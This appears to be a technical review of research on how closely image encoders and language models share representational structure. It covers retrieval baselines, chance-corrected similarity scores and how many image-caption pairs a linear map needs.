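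Human categories also shaped MAE's training data. MAE received no labels, but its photographs came from a collection that people had assembled around 1,000 named categories, and such a collection contains more pictures of a single clear object than an unsorted sample of the visible world would. This bias is much weaker than ResNet's, because MAE had no information about which photographs shared a name. Testing an encoder trained on unsorted pictures would show how much the bias matters.

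### Model size

Li and colleagues report that, within each family, larger language models matched the image encoders better. They describe the growth as log-linear, with each doubling in size adding about the same number of percentage points, and did not see it level off. *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* later reported that models that were better at language modeling also showed better visual generalization.

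The 2023 tables give scores for all twelve language models in that version. Averaging P@100 over their three groups of concepts gives these values with ResNet152:

| Family | P@100, with the number of parameters in brackets |
|---|---|
| BERT | 24% (4.4M), 35% (11.3M), 41% (29.1M), 43% (41.7M), 52% (110M), 54% (340M) |
| GPT-2 | 14% (124M), 54% (774M), 56% (1.5B) |
| OPT | 47% (125M), 63% (6.7B), 65% (30B) |

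The score rises at every step, which fits the claim of no saturation, but the gains per doubling of parameters are smaller at the largest sizes. OPT gained about 2.7 points per doubling between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and about 1.1 points per doubling from there to 30 billion. In the other two families, the last step also brought the smallest gain per doubling. The gains would have to shrink eventually, because the score is a percentage and cannot exceed 100.

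Factors other than size also affected the scores. The smallest GPT-2 and OPT models have almost the same number of parameters and both process text from left to right, but GPT-2 scored 14 percent and OPT scored 47 percent. In the 2024 version, LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters scored within about a point of OPT-30B when paired with ResNet152. The families differ in training data as well as size, so comparisons between them cannot isolate the effect of size.

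The group call the gain from larger image encoders marginal compared with the gain from larger language models. The 2023 tables support this contrast less well after adjusting for the range of model sizes. With OPT-30B, moving from MAE-Base to MAE-Huge added 11 to 12 points in every group of concepts, for about seven times as many parameters. Moving from ResNet18 to ResNet152 added 6 to 8 points for about five times as many. With ResNet152, a 240-fold increase in OPT's parameters added 16 to 22 points. On average, each doubling of parameters added about 4 points for MAE, 3 for ResNet and 2 for OPT.

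SegFormer followed the claimed pattern more closely. Its scores rose from B0, the smallest model, to B3, then leveled off. The experiment supports a benefit from larger language models, but it does not establish that image encoder size matters less. The image encoders covered a much narrower range of sizes, and all were trained on the same fairly small collection of photographs.

### Concepts that are hard to map

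Li and colleagues then sorted the held-out concepts by four properties. These are the P@100 scores for ResNet152 and OPT-30B:

| Property | Easiest group | Middle group | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings | one: 57.2% | two or three: 39.6% | four or more: 25.4% |
| Frequency rank of the name in Wikipedia | beyond 100,000: 64.0% | 10,000 to 100,000: 56.1% | top 10,000: 24.7% |
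| Variety of the name's vectors across sentences | low: 67.6% | medium: 65.1% | high: 43.7% |
| Variety of the concept's images | low: 70.5% | medium: 63.4% | high: 58.4% |

They took the number of meanings from BabelNet, a machine-readable multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia. For the breakdowns by meaning and frequency, they scored each name separately. If three of a class's four names were among the nearest 100 words, the class counted as 75 percent correct instead of fully correct.

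The effect of multiple meanings is to be expected, because a word like "crane" gets a single vector for all its senses, while the images in a class show only one of them. No rotation fitted on other concepts can separate the senses combined in that vector.

BabelNet did not cover many of the names, particularly those of more than one word, and each split had only about 280 names with a known number of meanings. The group therefore used a second measure that needs no dictionary. For n vectors v₁ to vₙ of one concept, dispersion is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

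d = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(vⱼ, vₖ)), summed over all pairs with k < j.

This formula measures how much a name's use varies when it is applied to the name's vectors in different sentences. Names with high dispersion were harder to match for all the language models. The same formula applied to images gives the last row of the table.

Common words did worst, which is surprising because a language model has seen them most often. Frequent words tend to have more meanings, so the effect of frequency may largely be an effect of having more meanings. Comparing common and rare words with the same number of meanings would separate the two. Rare words may also do better because many of them name particular species, and a picture of a rare bird only has to land near bird names in general to have a good chance of a match at k = 100.

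The evidence on image variety is less consistent than the evidence on multiple meanings, whose effect appears in both versions of the paper. ResNet152 did better on concepts whose images resembled one another, and SegFormer gave mixed results. For MAE-Huge with OPT-30B, P@100 in the 2023 version rose from 58.9 percent for the least varied concepts to 66.4 percent for the most varied, which Li and colleagues called surprising. In the 2024 version it fell from 56.7 to 54.3 percent. Between versions they changed both the set of concepts and the part of MAE from which they took the vectors, and either change could explain the reversal.

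### Verbs and adjectives

The ImageNet concepts are all nouns. To test other parts of speech, Li and colleagues used a second dictionary with 1,337 nouns, 196 verbs and 157 adjectives, each with at least 22 images. Only these 1,690 words were candidates, so random guessing gives a P@100 of about 6 percent, and the scores are not comparable with those on ImageNet.

In the first test they mixed the three kinds of word in both the fit and the test. In the second they fitted the map on nouns alone and tested it on verbs and adjectives. The scores with OPT-30B were:

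| Image encoder | Fitted on | Tested on | P@1 | P@10 | P@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | all kinds | all kinds | 4.8% | 51.7% | 81.9% |
| ResNet152 | nouns | adjectives | 0.6% | 22.9% | 57.3% |
| ResNet152 | nouns | verbs | 0.0% | 13.8% | 61.2% |
| MAE-Huge | all kinds | all kinds | 6.7% | 45.6% | 77.8% |
| MAE-Huge | nouns | adjectives | 2.5% | 15.9% | 50.9% |
| MAE-Huge | nouns | verbs | 0.5% | 8.7% | 49.5% |

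The map fitted on nouns transfers, with a P@10 on verbs of 13.8 percent for ResNet152, against about 0.6 percent for guessing. This suggests that the relation between the two spaces is partly the same for actions and qualities as for objects, because a rotation that matched only the arrangement of nouns would have done no better than guessing on verbs.

The transfer is nevertheless coarse. The nearest word was almost never the correct verb, and the nearest 100 words make up about 6% of the 1,690 candidates. The candidates included the nouns used to fit the mapping, and a photograph of an action also shows people and objects. A picture for a verb may therefore be mapped closest to the noun for something visible in it, with the verb a little farther away.

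The group also ran this test with CLIP's image encoders, which were trained with captions. The best one reached a P@1 of 39.1 percent in the mixed test, against 6.9 percent for the best encoder trained only on images. Both were tested with the same language model and candidate words, so competition from synonyms cannot explain most of the image-only encoders' low P@1. The image-only encoders' vectors either hold less of the information needed to identify the exact word or hold it in a form that a rotation cannot match to the word space. Captions may not account for the whole difference, because CLIP was also trained on far more images. Li and colleagues warn against a direct comparison for that reason.

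### The number of known pairs

The main fits used roughly 5,000 image-word pairs. To find out how many were necessary, Li and colleagues repeated the fit with smaller parts of the dictionary, using OPT-30B and the largest encoder from each image family. They tested every map on the same 5,942 concepts. Maps fitted on as few as 297 pairs, 5 percent of the number of test concepts, scored well above chance. Li and colleagues put the chance level for P@100 in this test at just under 2 percent, which suggests that the candidate list was much shorter than 79,059 words and the task therefore easier.

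It is not obvious that 297 pairs are enough, because a rotation in 2,048 dimensions has 2,048 × 2,047/2, or about 2.1 million, free values, and 297 word vectors of that length supply only about 600,000 numbers. The Procrustes solution Q = UVᵀ comes from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, which has at most 297 nonzero singular values, so the data determine how Q acts on at most 297 directions of the image space. The remaining directions can be rotated in any way without changing the error on the fitted pairs.

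The undetermined directions do little harm if the image vectors hardly vary along them. The first 256 principal directions hold 98.0 percent of the variance of ResNet152's vectors and 97.4 percent of MAE-Huge's. A few hundred varied concepts probably cover most of that variance, so the arbitrary part of the rotation affects only a small part of each new picture's vector. This explains how a small dictionary can determine the map, but the rotation would still place new concepts near their names only if the relations between fitted and new concepts were similar in both spaces.

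## What random and shuffled baselines show

A P@100 of 64 percent is hard to judge without knowing how the same procedure scores on two unrelated spaces. Li and colleagues computed three baselines, each testing a different way to score well without shared structure.

| Baseline | P@1 | P@10 | P@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random retrieval | 0.0015% | 0.0153% | 0.1531% |
| Word length and frequency only | 0.0032% | 0.0127% | 0.6053% |
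| OPT-30B mapped to a shuffled copy of itself | 0.0000% | 0.0121% | 0.1105% |

The differences at k = 1 and k = 10 are too small to interpret. With about 1,780 held-out classes in a split, random guessing produces a hit at k = 10 about once every four splits.

### Luck, word length and word frequency

The random baseline is the score for picking 100 of the 79,059 candidate words at random. A class has 1.21 names on average, so the chance of including a correct one is 1.21 × 100/79,059, or 0.15 percent. Beating this baseline rules out only luck, because even a very shallow regularity shared by pictures and words would be enough.

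Li and colleagues tested whether word length and frequency could explain the main result. Frequent words may name frequently photographed objects, and long words may tend to name more complex ones. The researchers replaced each word vector with two numbers, the word's length and its frequency in English Wikipedia, and mapped the image vectors to those. The better of a Procrustes fit and ridge regression scored 0.61 percent, four times the score for random guessing but only about a hundredth of the best score with real word vectors. Length and frequency therefore cannot explain the main result.

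This baseline is less informative about whether image vectors contain information about frequency. Many words have the same length and almost the same frequency, so even a perfect prediction of both would often leave the right word outside the top 100. The baseline also leaves out other shallow properties, such as spelling. Li and colleagues list "palais", "palazzo" and "palatinate" as well as "palm" among the words nearest to the mapped pictures of a royal palm. Spelling probably lowers the scores, since pictures contain no information about it and similarly spelled words take up places in the top 100.

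Changing the pictures is another way to check for shallow signals. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) measured alignment for eight pairs of vision and language models on edited photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. Keeping only the foreground objects lowered the scores significantly, and keeping only the background lowered them further. This suggests the match depends on what a picture shows, though some of the drop could come from the editing, because cut-out pictures look unlike the photographs that image encoders learn from.

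### Why a map can fit shuffled pairs and still fail

For the third baseline, Li and colleagues shuffled OPT-30B's word vectors among the words and fitted a rotation between the original and the shuffled copy. They did this three times. Both spaces contain the same vectors, and therefore the same clusters and hubs, but the vectors are assigned to different words. The held-out score was no better than chance, so two spaces with the same overall shape do not match under this procedure unless the individual words correspond.

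A linear map can fit even shuffled pairs fairly well, so it has to be scored on held-out words. Li and colleagues' main fits used about 5,036 image-word pairs, and ResNet152's vectors have 2,048 coordinates. An unrestricted linear map between two spaces of that size has 4.2 million parameters and would be fitted to 10.3 million word-vector coordinates. On unrelated data, such a map would reach an R² of about 2,048/5,036, or 0.41, on the fitted pairs. On new pairs, it would do worse than predicting the average word vector for every picture. For normally distributed data, its squared error would be about 69 percent larger.

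A rotation has about half as many adjustable numbers as an unrestricted linear map, but it can also fit noise. If both sets of vectors were random and varied equally in all 2,048 directions, the best rotation would give the fitted pictures an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their randomly assigned words. Their similarities to other words would be within a few hundredths of zero, so nearly every fitted picture would be closest to its assigned word, and P@1 would be close to 100 percent on the fitted pairs and close to 0 on new ones. Real image vectors vary mostly along a few hundred directions, which makes shuffled pairs harder to fit, but a score on fitted pairs would still be inflated.

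The advantage disappears on held-out pairs because shuffled training pairs contain no information about which new picture belongs to which new word. The correct word is therefore no more likely to be near a new picture's mapped position than any other held-out word.

### Shuffling only within categories

Shuffling all the concepts removes agreement at every level, from the broad link between bird pictures and bird names to the specific link between heron pictures and the word "heron". A map that scores better than this baseline may have captured both links or only the broad one.

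Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 words fall into 20 categories of 50. A map always places a picture in the right category but arranges the members of each category at random. Its scores would be:

| Names used for scoring | P@1 | P@10 | P@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct names | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| Names shuffled across all 1,000 words | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Names shuffled within each category | 2% | 20% | 100% |

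The map scores twenty times as high as the full-shuffle baseline, but it cannot distinguish between members of the same category, such as a heron and a sparrow. If it captured these differences, shuffling within categories would lower the scores, but they stay the same.

Li and colleagues did not run this control, but their data would allow it. ImageNet's classes already belong to a hierarchy, so one could shuffle names within categories such as birds or tools, refit the rotation, and test it on held-out classes with their shuffled names. The gap between the score with the correct names and the average score over many shuffles would measure agreement finer than the chosen categories. Repeating the test with narrower categories, from animals to birds to ducks, would show at what level the agreement ends. The scores at k = 10 and k = 1 already suggest some agreement finer than groups of 100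 words, but that inference assumes a simple model of how a coarse map behaves, and this control would measure the agreement directly.

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of shuffle in a different setup in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. They connected DINOv2, an image encoder that learned without text or labels, to small Qwen3 language models through a neural network, and trained only that network on yes-or-no questions such as whether a picture contains a koala. The pictures covered 1,216 specific kinds of thing, grouped under 53 broader terms such as "animal". In the strictest test, training included no questions about the broader terms, but the combined model could still judge better than chance whether a new picture contained an animal or a bird.

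They then trained the connection on wrong labels. When they swapped names within a category, so that pictures of eagles were labeled "cardinal", the combined model still generalized to "bird". When they swapped names across categories, so that pictures of hummus were labeled "cardinal", the model performed at chance. Recognizing the broad category therefore required only that bird pictures be paired with any bird name.

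This supports the concern about the full shuffle, since the map still succeeded at the level of "bird" without any correct matches between species and names. But it does not show that the finer matches are missing from the two original spaces, because Xu and colleagues trained the map directly on every specific name, and a flexible network can learn arbitrary labels. Even language models with random weights did very well on the categories used in training. Testing the finer structure would require withholding some species from training and checking whether the map matches them to the right names.

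In *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020) separated broad from fine matches by scoring them differently. They took the vector for an object's name in a caption and searched for the matching piece of a photograph, using a small neural network trained on 1,400 kinds of object and tested on 200 others. As a control, they swapped whole categories in training, so that "cat" went with pictures of dogs and "dog" with pictures of trees.

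| Text vectors | Right kind of object ranked first | Exact picture piece ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random retrieval | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Swapped categories | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GloVe | 87.3% | 5.1% |
| BERT-Base | 88.1% | 12.0% |

Swapping categories destroyed both kinds of match, as expected. The comparison between GloVe and BERT is more informative about fine structure. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every caption, so it can match a caption to images of cats but not to the particular cat described. Its score of 5.1 percent is therefore roughly what category information alone can achieve. BERT's vectors change with the rest of the sentence, and its score was more than twice as high. Ilharco and colleagues found that BERT's advantage disappeared as they hid more of the caption.

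In this test, text vectors matched both the kinds of object and the details of individual pictures. The image features came from an object detector trained on labeled examples of all 1,600 kinds of object, so the result is weaker evidence about encoders trained without language. The result also concerns different pictures of one kind of thing, so it doesn't show whether the spaces agree about how herons, storks and sparrows are related.

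### Chance levels with short word lists

The chance level for P@100 depends on the length of the candidate list, because 100 words make up a larger share of a shorter list. With 79,059 candidates, Li and colleagues' best P@100 of 64.1 percent is about 420 times chance. Their test with nouns, verbs and adjectives had only 1,690 candidates, which raises the chance level to 5.9 percent (they report it as below 8 percent). The best score on that test, 81.9 percent, is higher but only about 14 times chance.

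The 5.9 percent baseline is probably too low for verbs and adjectives. A map that placed each verb picture at random among the list's 196 verbs would have a P@100 of 100/196, or 51 percent. The maps fitted on nouns scored between 49.5 and 61.2 percent on verbs. Random placement among the 157 adjectives would give 64 percent for adjective pictures, more than any of the three image encoders achieved. The P@100 results are therefore no evidence that the maps distinguish between adjectives, and only weak evidence that they distinguish between verbs.

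The scores at k = 10 are more convincing. The maps scored 8.7 to 13.8 percent for verbs and 15.9 to 22.9 percent for adjectives, while knowing only the part of speech would give 5.1 and 6.4 percent. The maps evidently carried some information about particular verbs and adjectives, but much less than a comparison with random retrieval suggests. Shuffling names within each part of speech would give the appropriate baseline.

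### How width and depth inflate similarity scores

Scores that compare whole spaces lack the simple chance level that retrieval has. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA and several related scores rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. This rise could be mistaken for the convergence that larger models supposedly show.

Vector width, meaning the number of coordinates, is one cause. Suppose image vectors with p coordinates and text vectors with q coordinates describe the same n items but are otherwise unrelated. Each entry of the matrix XᵀY/(n − 1) is the covariance between one image coordinate and one text coordinate. For uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the entry averages zero, but in a finite sample it is almost never exactly zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). The matrix has pq entries, so the expected sum of squares is

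E‖XᵀY/(n − 1)‖² = pq/(n − 1).

This sum is the numerator of CKA. When the vectors have few coordinates relative to the number of items, the denominator grows only as √p × √q, so the chance level grows roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates divided by the number of items. With 1,024 items, the approximation that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe quote gives a CKA of 0.11 for unrelated vectors with 128 coordinates and 0.80 for those with 4,096.

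Width also inflates CKA when the two spaces share some signal. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which two sets of random vectors share part of their signal. For a fixed number of items, CKA approaches 1 as the number of coordinates grows, however weak the shared part is. With enough coordinates, any two items become almost perpendicular in both spaces, so the two Gram matrices look alike whatever the items are.

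Mutual k-NN avoids this problem, since its chance level does not depend on the number of coordinates.

Depth is the other cause. A network has many layers, and researchers rarely know in advance which ones should match, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer image encoder and a 32-layer language model offer 768 comparisons. If each comparison had a 5 percent chance of passing some threshold by accident, and all were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 40 percent for 10 comparisons and over 99 percent for 100. Neighboring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers. Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum of M comparisons by

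μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary and C is a constant. They confirmed the effect with simulated models made of unrelated random layers. The highest CKA was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

Larger networks usually have both wider vectors and more layers, so the effects of width and depth together can make agreement appear to increase as models grow.

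### The permutation procedure

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by applying the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, to shuffled data:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers with the true pairing of images and texts, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the texts at random, using the same new order for every layer of the language model. Recompute all the layer comparisons and again keep the highest score.
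3. Repeat the shuffle K times, where K is usually between 200 and 500.
4. Sort the true score together with the K shuffled scores, and set a threshold τ that leaves the top 5 percent above it. With K = 200, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
5. Report the calibrated score, max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0), along with the p-value.

If the highest raw score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. A raw score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would again favor models with more layers.

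In simulations with unrelated data, the procedure had a false positive rate of at most 5 percent. Its corrected CKA also closely matched debiased CKA, although the procedure uses no formula specific to CKA.

### Results for 204 pairs of models

The group then repeated the experiment behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They used 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia and 204 combinations of image and language models, including two kinds of CLIP encoder. For each score, they computed how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

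| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, 10 neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, 100 neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs, all with DINOv2 image encoders, because that score takes much longer to compute. The other rows use all 204 pairs.

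Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they converge on which items are neighbors but not in overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The evidence against convergence in overall geometry is strong but not uniform, since correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are much weaker than before correction but still positive. The evidence is clearest with debiased CKA, where a correlation of 0.65 remained after the group removed only the bias from width, but vanished once they also corrected for choosing the best layers.

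All 204 pairs of image and language models scored significantly above the shuffled data on both global and local scores, and most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. Image and language models therefore share some overall geometry, but these results give little reason to think that better language models share more of it.

The permutation test has the same limitation as Li and colleagues' shuffled baseline. It exchanges texts across the whole collection, so an article about a church can be paired with a picture of a frog. Two models could therefore pass the test by agreeing only on broad topics, and Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue that the surviving neighborhood agreement is coarse. Gröger and colleagues note that data with natural groups violate an assumption of their test, and they recommend shuffling within groups or exchanging whole groups in that case.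 For images and captions, shuffling within topics would also test whether the models agree on finer distinctions.

### Whether the objection applies to retrieval

The Procrustes distance in the permutation study is the error left on the same items that determined the rotation, and a rotation can fit unrelated items better when the vectors have more coordinates. With 1,024 random items and 1,024 equally varied coordinates, the best rotation gives unrelated partners an average cosine similarity of about 0.75. Li and colleagues also used Procrustes fits, but they scored only concepts that the fit had not used. If the two spaces were unrelated, extra coordinates would not help the rotation find the right words for those concepts.

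Choosing the best layers, as Li and colleagues did for MAE, could also inflate retrieval scores, but only slightly. With 1,780 test classes, even picking the best of 768 layer pairs by test score would have raised the expected P@100 for unrelated spaces only from 0.15 percent to about 0.5 percent. Both effects are far too small to explain a score of 64 percent.

The width of BERT's vectors may still affect the trend with model size. The smallest BERT model's vectors have only 128 coordinates, so PCA had to reduce ResNet152's vectors from 2,048 coordinates to 128 before the fit. Larger BERT models required less reduction. In the 2023 results, P@100 rose from 24 to 35 percent when the width of BERT's vectors doubled from 128 to 256, but only from 41 to 43 percent between two models of different depth that both have 512 coordinates.

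These gains are real improvements in retrieval, unlike the inflated CKA scores, but they may partly reflect how much detail the vectors can hold rather than how similarly the models arrange concepts. Reducing all the models' vectors to the same number of dimensions before fitting would help separate the two explanations.

### Untrained encoders and same-modality pairs

Permutation tests show how far a score is above chance, but little about how high it could reasonably be. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of model pair: untrained models with random weights, independently trained image and text encoders, encoders trained jointly on images and captions, and two encoders of the same modality.

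Testing untrained models differs from shuffling because every picture keeps its own caption. A crowded scene may have a longer caption than a picture of a single object, for instance, and even random networks could preserve traces of both the scene's complexity and the caption's length. If untrained models scored as high as trained ones, the agreement would come from the inputs and the design of the networks rather than from anything they had learned. Merullo and colleagues' captioning experiment included a similar control, an untrained image network that almost never led to the right animal name.

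For the other three kinds of pair, Herbst and colleagues report these mutual k-NN scores, with ten neighbors among 1,024 items. COCO has short captions written by people, and DOCCI has long, detailed ones.

| Models | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, trained jointly | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP, trained jointly | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Best independent image and text encoders | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
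| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, trained jointly | 0.407 | 0.445 |
| Two encoders of the same modality | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The chance level is 0.0098, so the independent encoders agree about 30 times as often as unrelated ones would. The best pairs, DINOv2 or DINOv3 with a large text encoder, scored above CLIP and SigLIP 2 on both collections. Mutual k-NN measures agreement between a picture's neighbors and its caption's neighbors, which CLIP's training does not directly reward. That training brings each picture close to its own caption, as retrieval requires, so the higher scores do not mean that the independent pairs are better at matching pictures with captions. The independent pairs also use much newer text encoders than CLIP does.

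The gap between 0.3 and 0.5 suggests that independent vision and language encoders share much, but not all, of the neighborhood structure that two encoders of one modality share. The same-modality score is hard to match because two image encoders receive the same photograph, whereas a caption omits much of what the photograph shows. When Herbst and colleagues shortened the DOCCI captions without changing the pictures, the image-text scores fell. With the short, noisy captions of the Wikipedia collection, the highest score between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was only 0.143, while pairs of image encoders reached 0.538. Some of the gap therefore comes from information missing from the captions, so a low score does not by itself show that the encoders organize the same information differently.

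## How many image and caption pairs a linear map needs

Li and colleagues matched averages over many photographs with averages over many sentences, and scored well above chance using 297 known pairs. A map between single photographs and their captions needs more pairs, because it has to separate what a photograph and its caption share from details that averaging would have removed.

In *Is Cross-modal Information Retrieval Possible without Training?*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted linear maps on 29,783 image-caption pairs from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with captions written by people. The image encoder was a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labeled ImageNet pictures, and the text encoders were BERT and RoBERTa. They computed both a least-squares map and a Procrustes fit and reported whichever did better. One of the two sometimes failed, but they do not say which,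 so we cannot tell from their results whether a rotation is enough.

On 1,000 new pairs, the map from RoBERTa's space put the right photograph among the ten nearest for 56.3 percent of captions, compared with 1 percent for random guessing. Retrieval papers call this score recall at 10, which is the same as P@10 when each query has one correct answer. From image to caption, BERT scored 50.5 percent. That rose to 75.9 percent when Choi and colleagues replaced BERT with a version trained further on sentences alone, which improved its sentence vectors. The pairs and the kind of map stayed the same, so much of BERT's low score came from poor sentence vectors rather than a lack of shared structure between pictures and text.

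### Anchors in place of a fitted map

*ASIF* (Norelli, Fumero and colleagues, 2022) compares pictures with texts without fitting a map. It uses a collection of captioned pictures as anchors. A new picture is represented by a list of its similarities to all the anchor pictures, and a new text by a list of its similarities to all the anchor captions. Entry i of each list refers to the same captioned picture, so the two lists can be compared directly. Rotating either space leaves the lists unchanged.

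The method is closer to a linear map than it looks. Let the anchor pictures be the rows of X and their captions the rows of Y, all with length 1. The lists for a picture x and a text y are then Xx and Yy, and their inner product is

(Xx)ᵀ(Yy) = xᵀ(XᵀY)y.

In this simplest form, ASIF scores a picture against a text with the matrix XᵀY, which also determines the Procrustes fit. Procrustes sets the singular values of XᵀY to 1, while ASIF keeps them and so gives the most weight to the directions with the most shared variance.

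ASIF used 1.6 million pairs. According to the thesis *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), that is up to 250 times fewer than earlier multimodal models used for comparable accuracy in naming a picture's category. ASIF does much worse with fewer pairs. In *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, Jona Ruthardt and colleagues ran it with 83,000 pairs from COCO and got 9.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A trained map evidently makes better use of each pair. A four-layer network they trained on the same pairs, with the same image and text vectors, reached 36.9 percent. With 563,000 pairs from the web, ASIF scored 21.6 percent and the network 51.5 percent.

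### Categories missing from the fit

Before building ShareLock, the system that includes the four-layer network, Ruthardt and colleagues ran a stricter test with a single linear projection from a language model's space into DINOv2's image space. They divided the categories in four image datasets into two groups, fitted the projection on one group and tested it on photographs from the other. This kept the test categories out of the fitting data, whereas web captions mention almost everything and may include them.

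They trained the projection with a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity of matching images and texts relative to the mismatched ones in the same batch. The texts were category names, Wikipedia articles, or articles that another language model wrote in Wikipedia's style. These are the accuracies with the generated articles:

| Language model | Animals | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet | Average |
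|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 60.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% | 36.8% | 45.0% |
| BERT-Large | 25.2% | 10.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2% | 5% | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Gemma had the best average, 45.0 percent. Although it was trained only on text, it came close to CLIP's text encoder, which was trained with pictures and averaged 46.7 percent in this kind of test.

The bird and aircraft scores are the most relevant to whether a linear map preserves fine structure. A map that could only identify birds as birds would score 2 percent on the bird collection, because all 50 candidates are birds. Gemma scored 43.1 percent, so a linear map can distinguish between species that were absent from the fit. Li and colleagues could not show this with a P@100 among 79,059 words, though the map here had to choose among only 50 species, and the fit included many other birds.

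The number of photographs overstates how much the map had to learn from. The animal collection has 40 categories for fitting, so with category names the map received thousands of pictures but only 40 different texts. Ruthardt and colleagues also used generated articles split into sentences, which supply many more distinct texts and more information about each category. Either difference could explain why Gemma's average rose from 42.8 percent with names to 45.0 percent with articles.

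### Ten thousand pairs and a million unmatched examples

Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *SOTAlign*, asked how well a small number of pairs would work if unmatched images and texts were also available. Their standard setup used 10,000 image-caption pairs, plus up to a million unmatched images and a million unmatched texts. All came from CC3M, a collection of images and their descriptions taken from web pages. The encoders were DINOv3 for images and NV-Embed-v2 for text.

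The first stage fits a linear map on the 10,000 pairs. Roschmann and colleagues compared three ways to fit it, each of which maps both images and texts into a common space. The first was a version of Procrustes with one semi-orthogonal matrix for images and another for texts. The second was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a direction in each space so that the images' positions along one correlate as strongly as possible with the texts' positions along the other, then repeats this for further directions. The third was a pair of linear layers trained with a contrastive loss.

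The second stage uses this map as a teacher for a new one:

1. Take a batch of unmatched images and texts and compute all their similarities under the teacher.
2. Turn the similarities into a soft matching by optimal transport. Each image distributes a total weight of 1 over the texts, mostly to similar ones, and each text must also receive a total of 1. No text can therefore become the match for a large share of the images.
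3. Compute the same kind of soft matching under the new map, and adjust the new map to bring the two matchings closer.
4. At the same time, train the new map to match the 10,000 true pairs.

These are the P@1 scores on COCO, averaged over both search directions:

| First stage | First stage alone | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 21.1% | 30.0% |
| CCA | 21.5% | 30.3% |
| Contrastive linear layers | 24.2% | 28.5% |

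Random guessing would score below 0.1 percent. The Procrustes result is the most informative about shared geometry because its map was close to a rotation and could drop directions but not stretch them. It still achieved almost 90 percent of the unrestricted linear layers' score.

The new map in the second stage is also linear, so the improvement from about 21 to 30 percent came from finding a better linear map rather than a more flexible one. The 10,000 pairs alone had not determined the map well enough to capture all the linear structure that the two encoders share.

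### Why no single number is enough

More pairs help, but their source matters just as much. The rows without unmatched examples use the contrastive linear layers, and the COCO column again averages P@1 over both directions:

| Known pairs | Unmatched examples | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the web | none | 24.2% | 35.6% |
| 10,000 from the web | 1 million images and texts | 30.3% | 46.1% |
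| 10,000 from COCO | none | 36.6% | 21.8% |
| 10,000 from COCO | 1 million images and texts | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| 1 million from the web | none | 40.5% | 56.4% |

Using a hundred times as many web pairs raised the score on COCO by 16 points. Replacing the original web pairs with the same number of COCO pairs raised it by 12. COCO's captions match those in the test but cover few kinds of object, and the map fitted on them was much worse at identifying ImageNet's categories.

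The choice of encoders also matters. With 10,000 web pairs and the unmatched examples, DINOv2 and the text encoder Nemotron-8B reached 32.4 percent on ImageNet. Replacing Nemotron-8B with NV-Embed-v2 raised this to 42.5 percent. This gain of 10.1 points was larger than the 6.9 points gained by adding the unmatched examples with Nemotron-8B.

Roschmann and colleagues also varied the number of known pairs from 100 to 100,000. Their method performed as well as the contrastive linear layers with about a quarter as many pairs, and its advantage was largest between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. Both failed with 100 pairs. An easier test also used 100 pairs, but these and the unmatched examples all came from COCO, and there were only 400 test items. In that test, their method ranked the correct answer in the top five about 35 percent of the time, compared with 1.25 percent for guessing. Whether 100 pairs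 are enough therefore depends partly on the number of wrong answers among the candidates.

### A formula for the minimum

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, derive a minimum from the theory of random matrices. Reduce both spaces to their first d principal components, and suppose that some direction in the image space correlates with one in the text space. If r is the square of that correlation, the pair of directions becomes detectable only when the number of known pairs exceeds

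n* = d(1 + 1/r).

Below a threshold number of image and caption pairs, chance correlations in the sample are as high as the real one, making it impossible to tell them apart. The threshold grows with the number of coordinates, d, because more coordinates offer more combinations that can correlate by chance.

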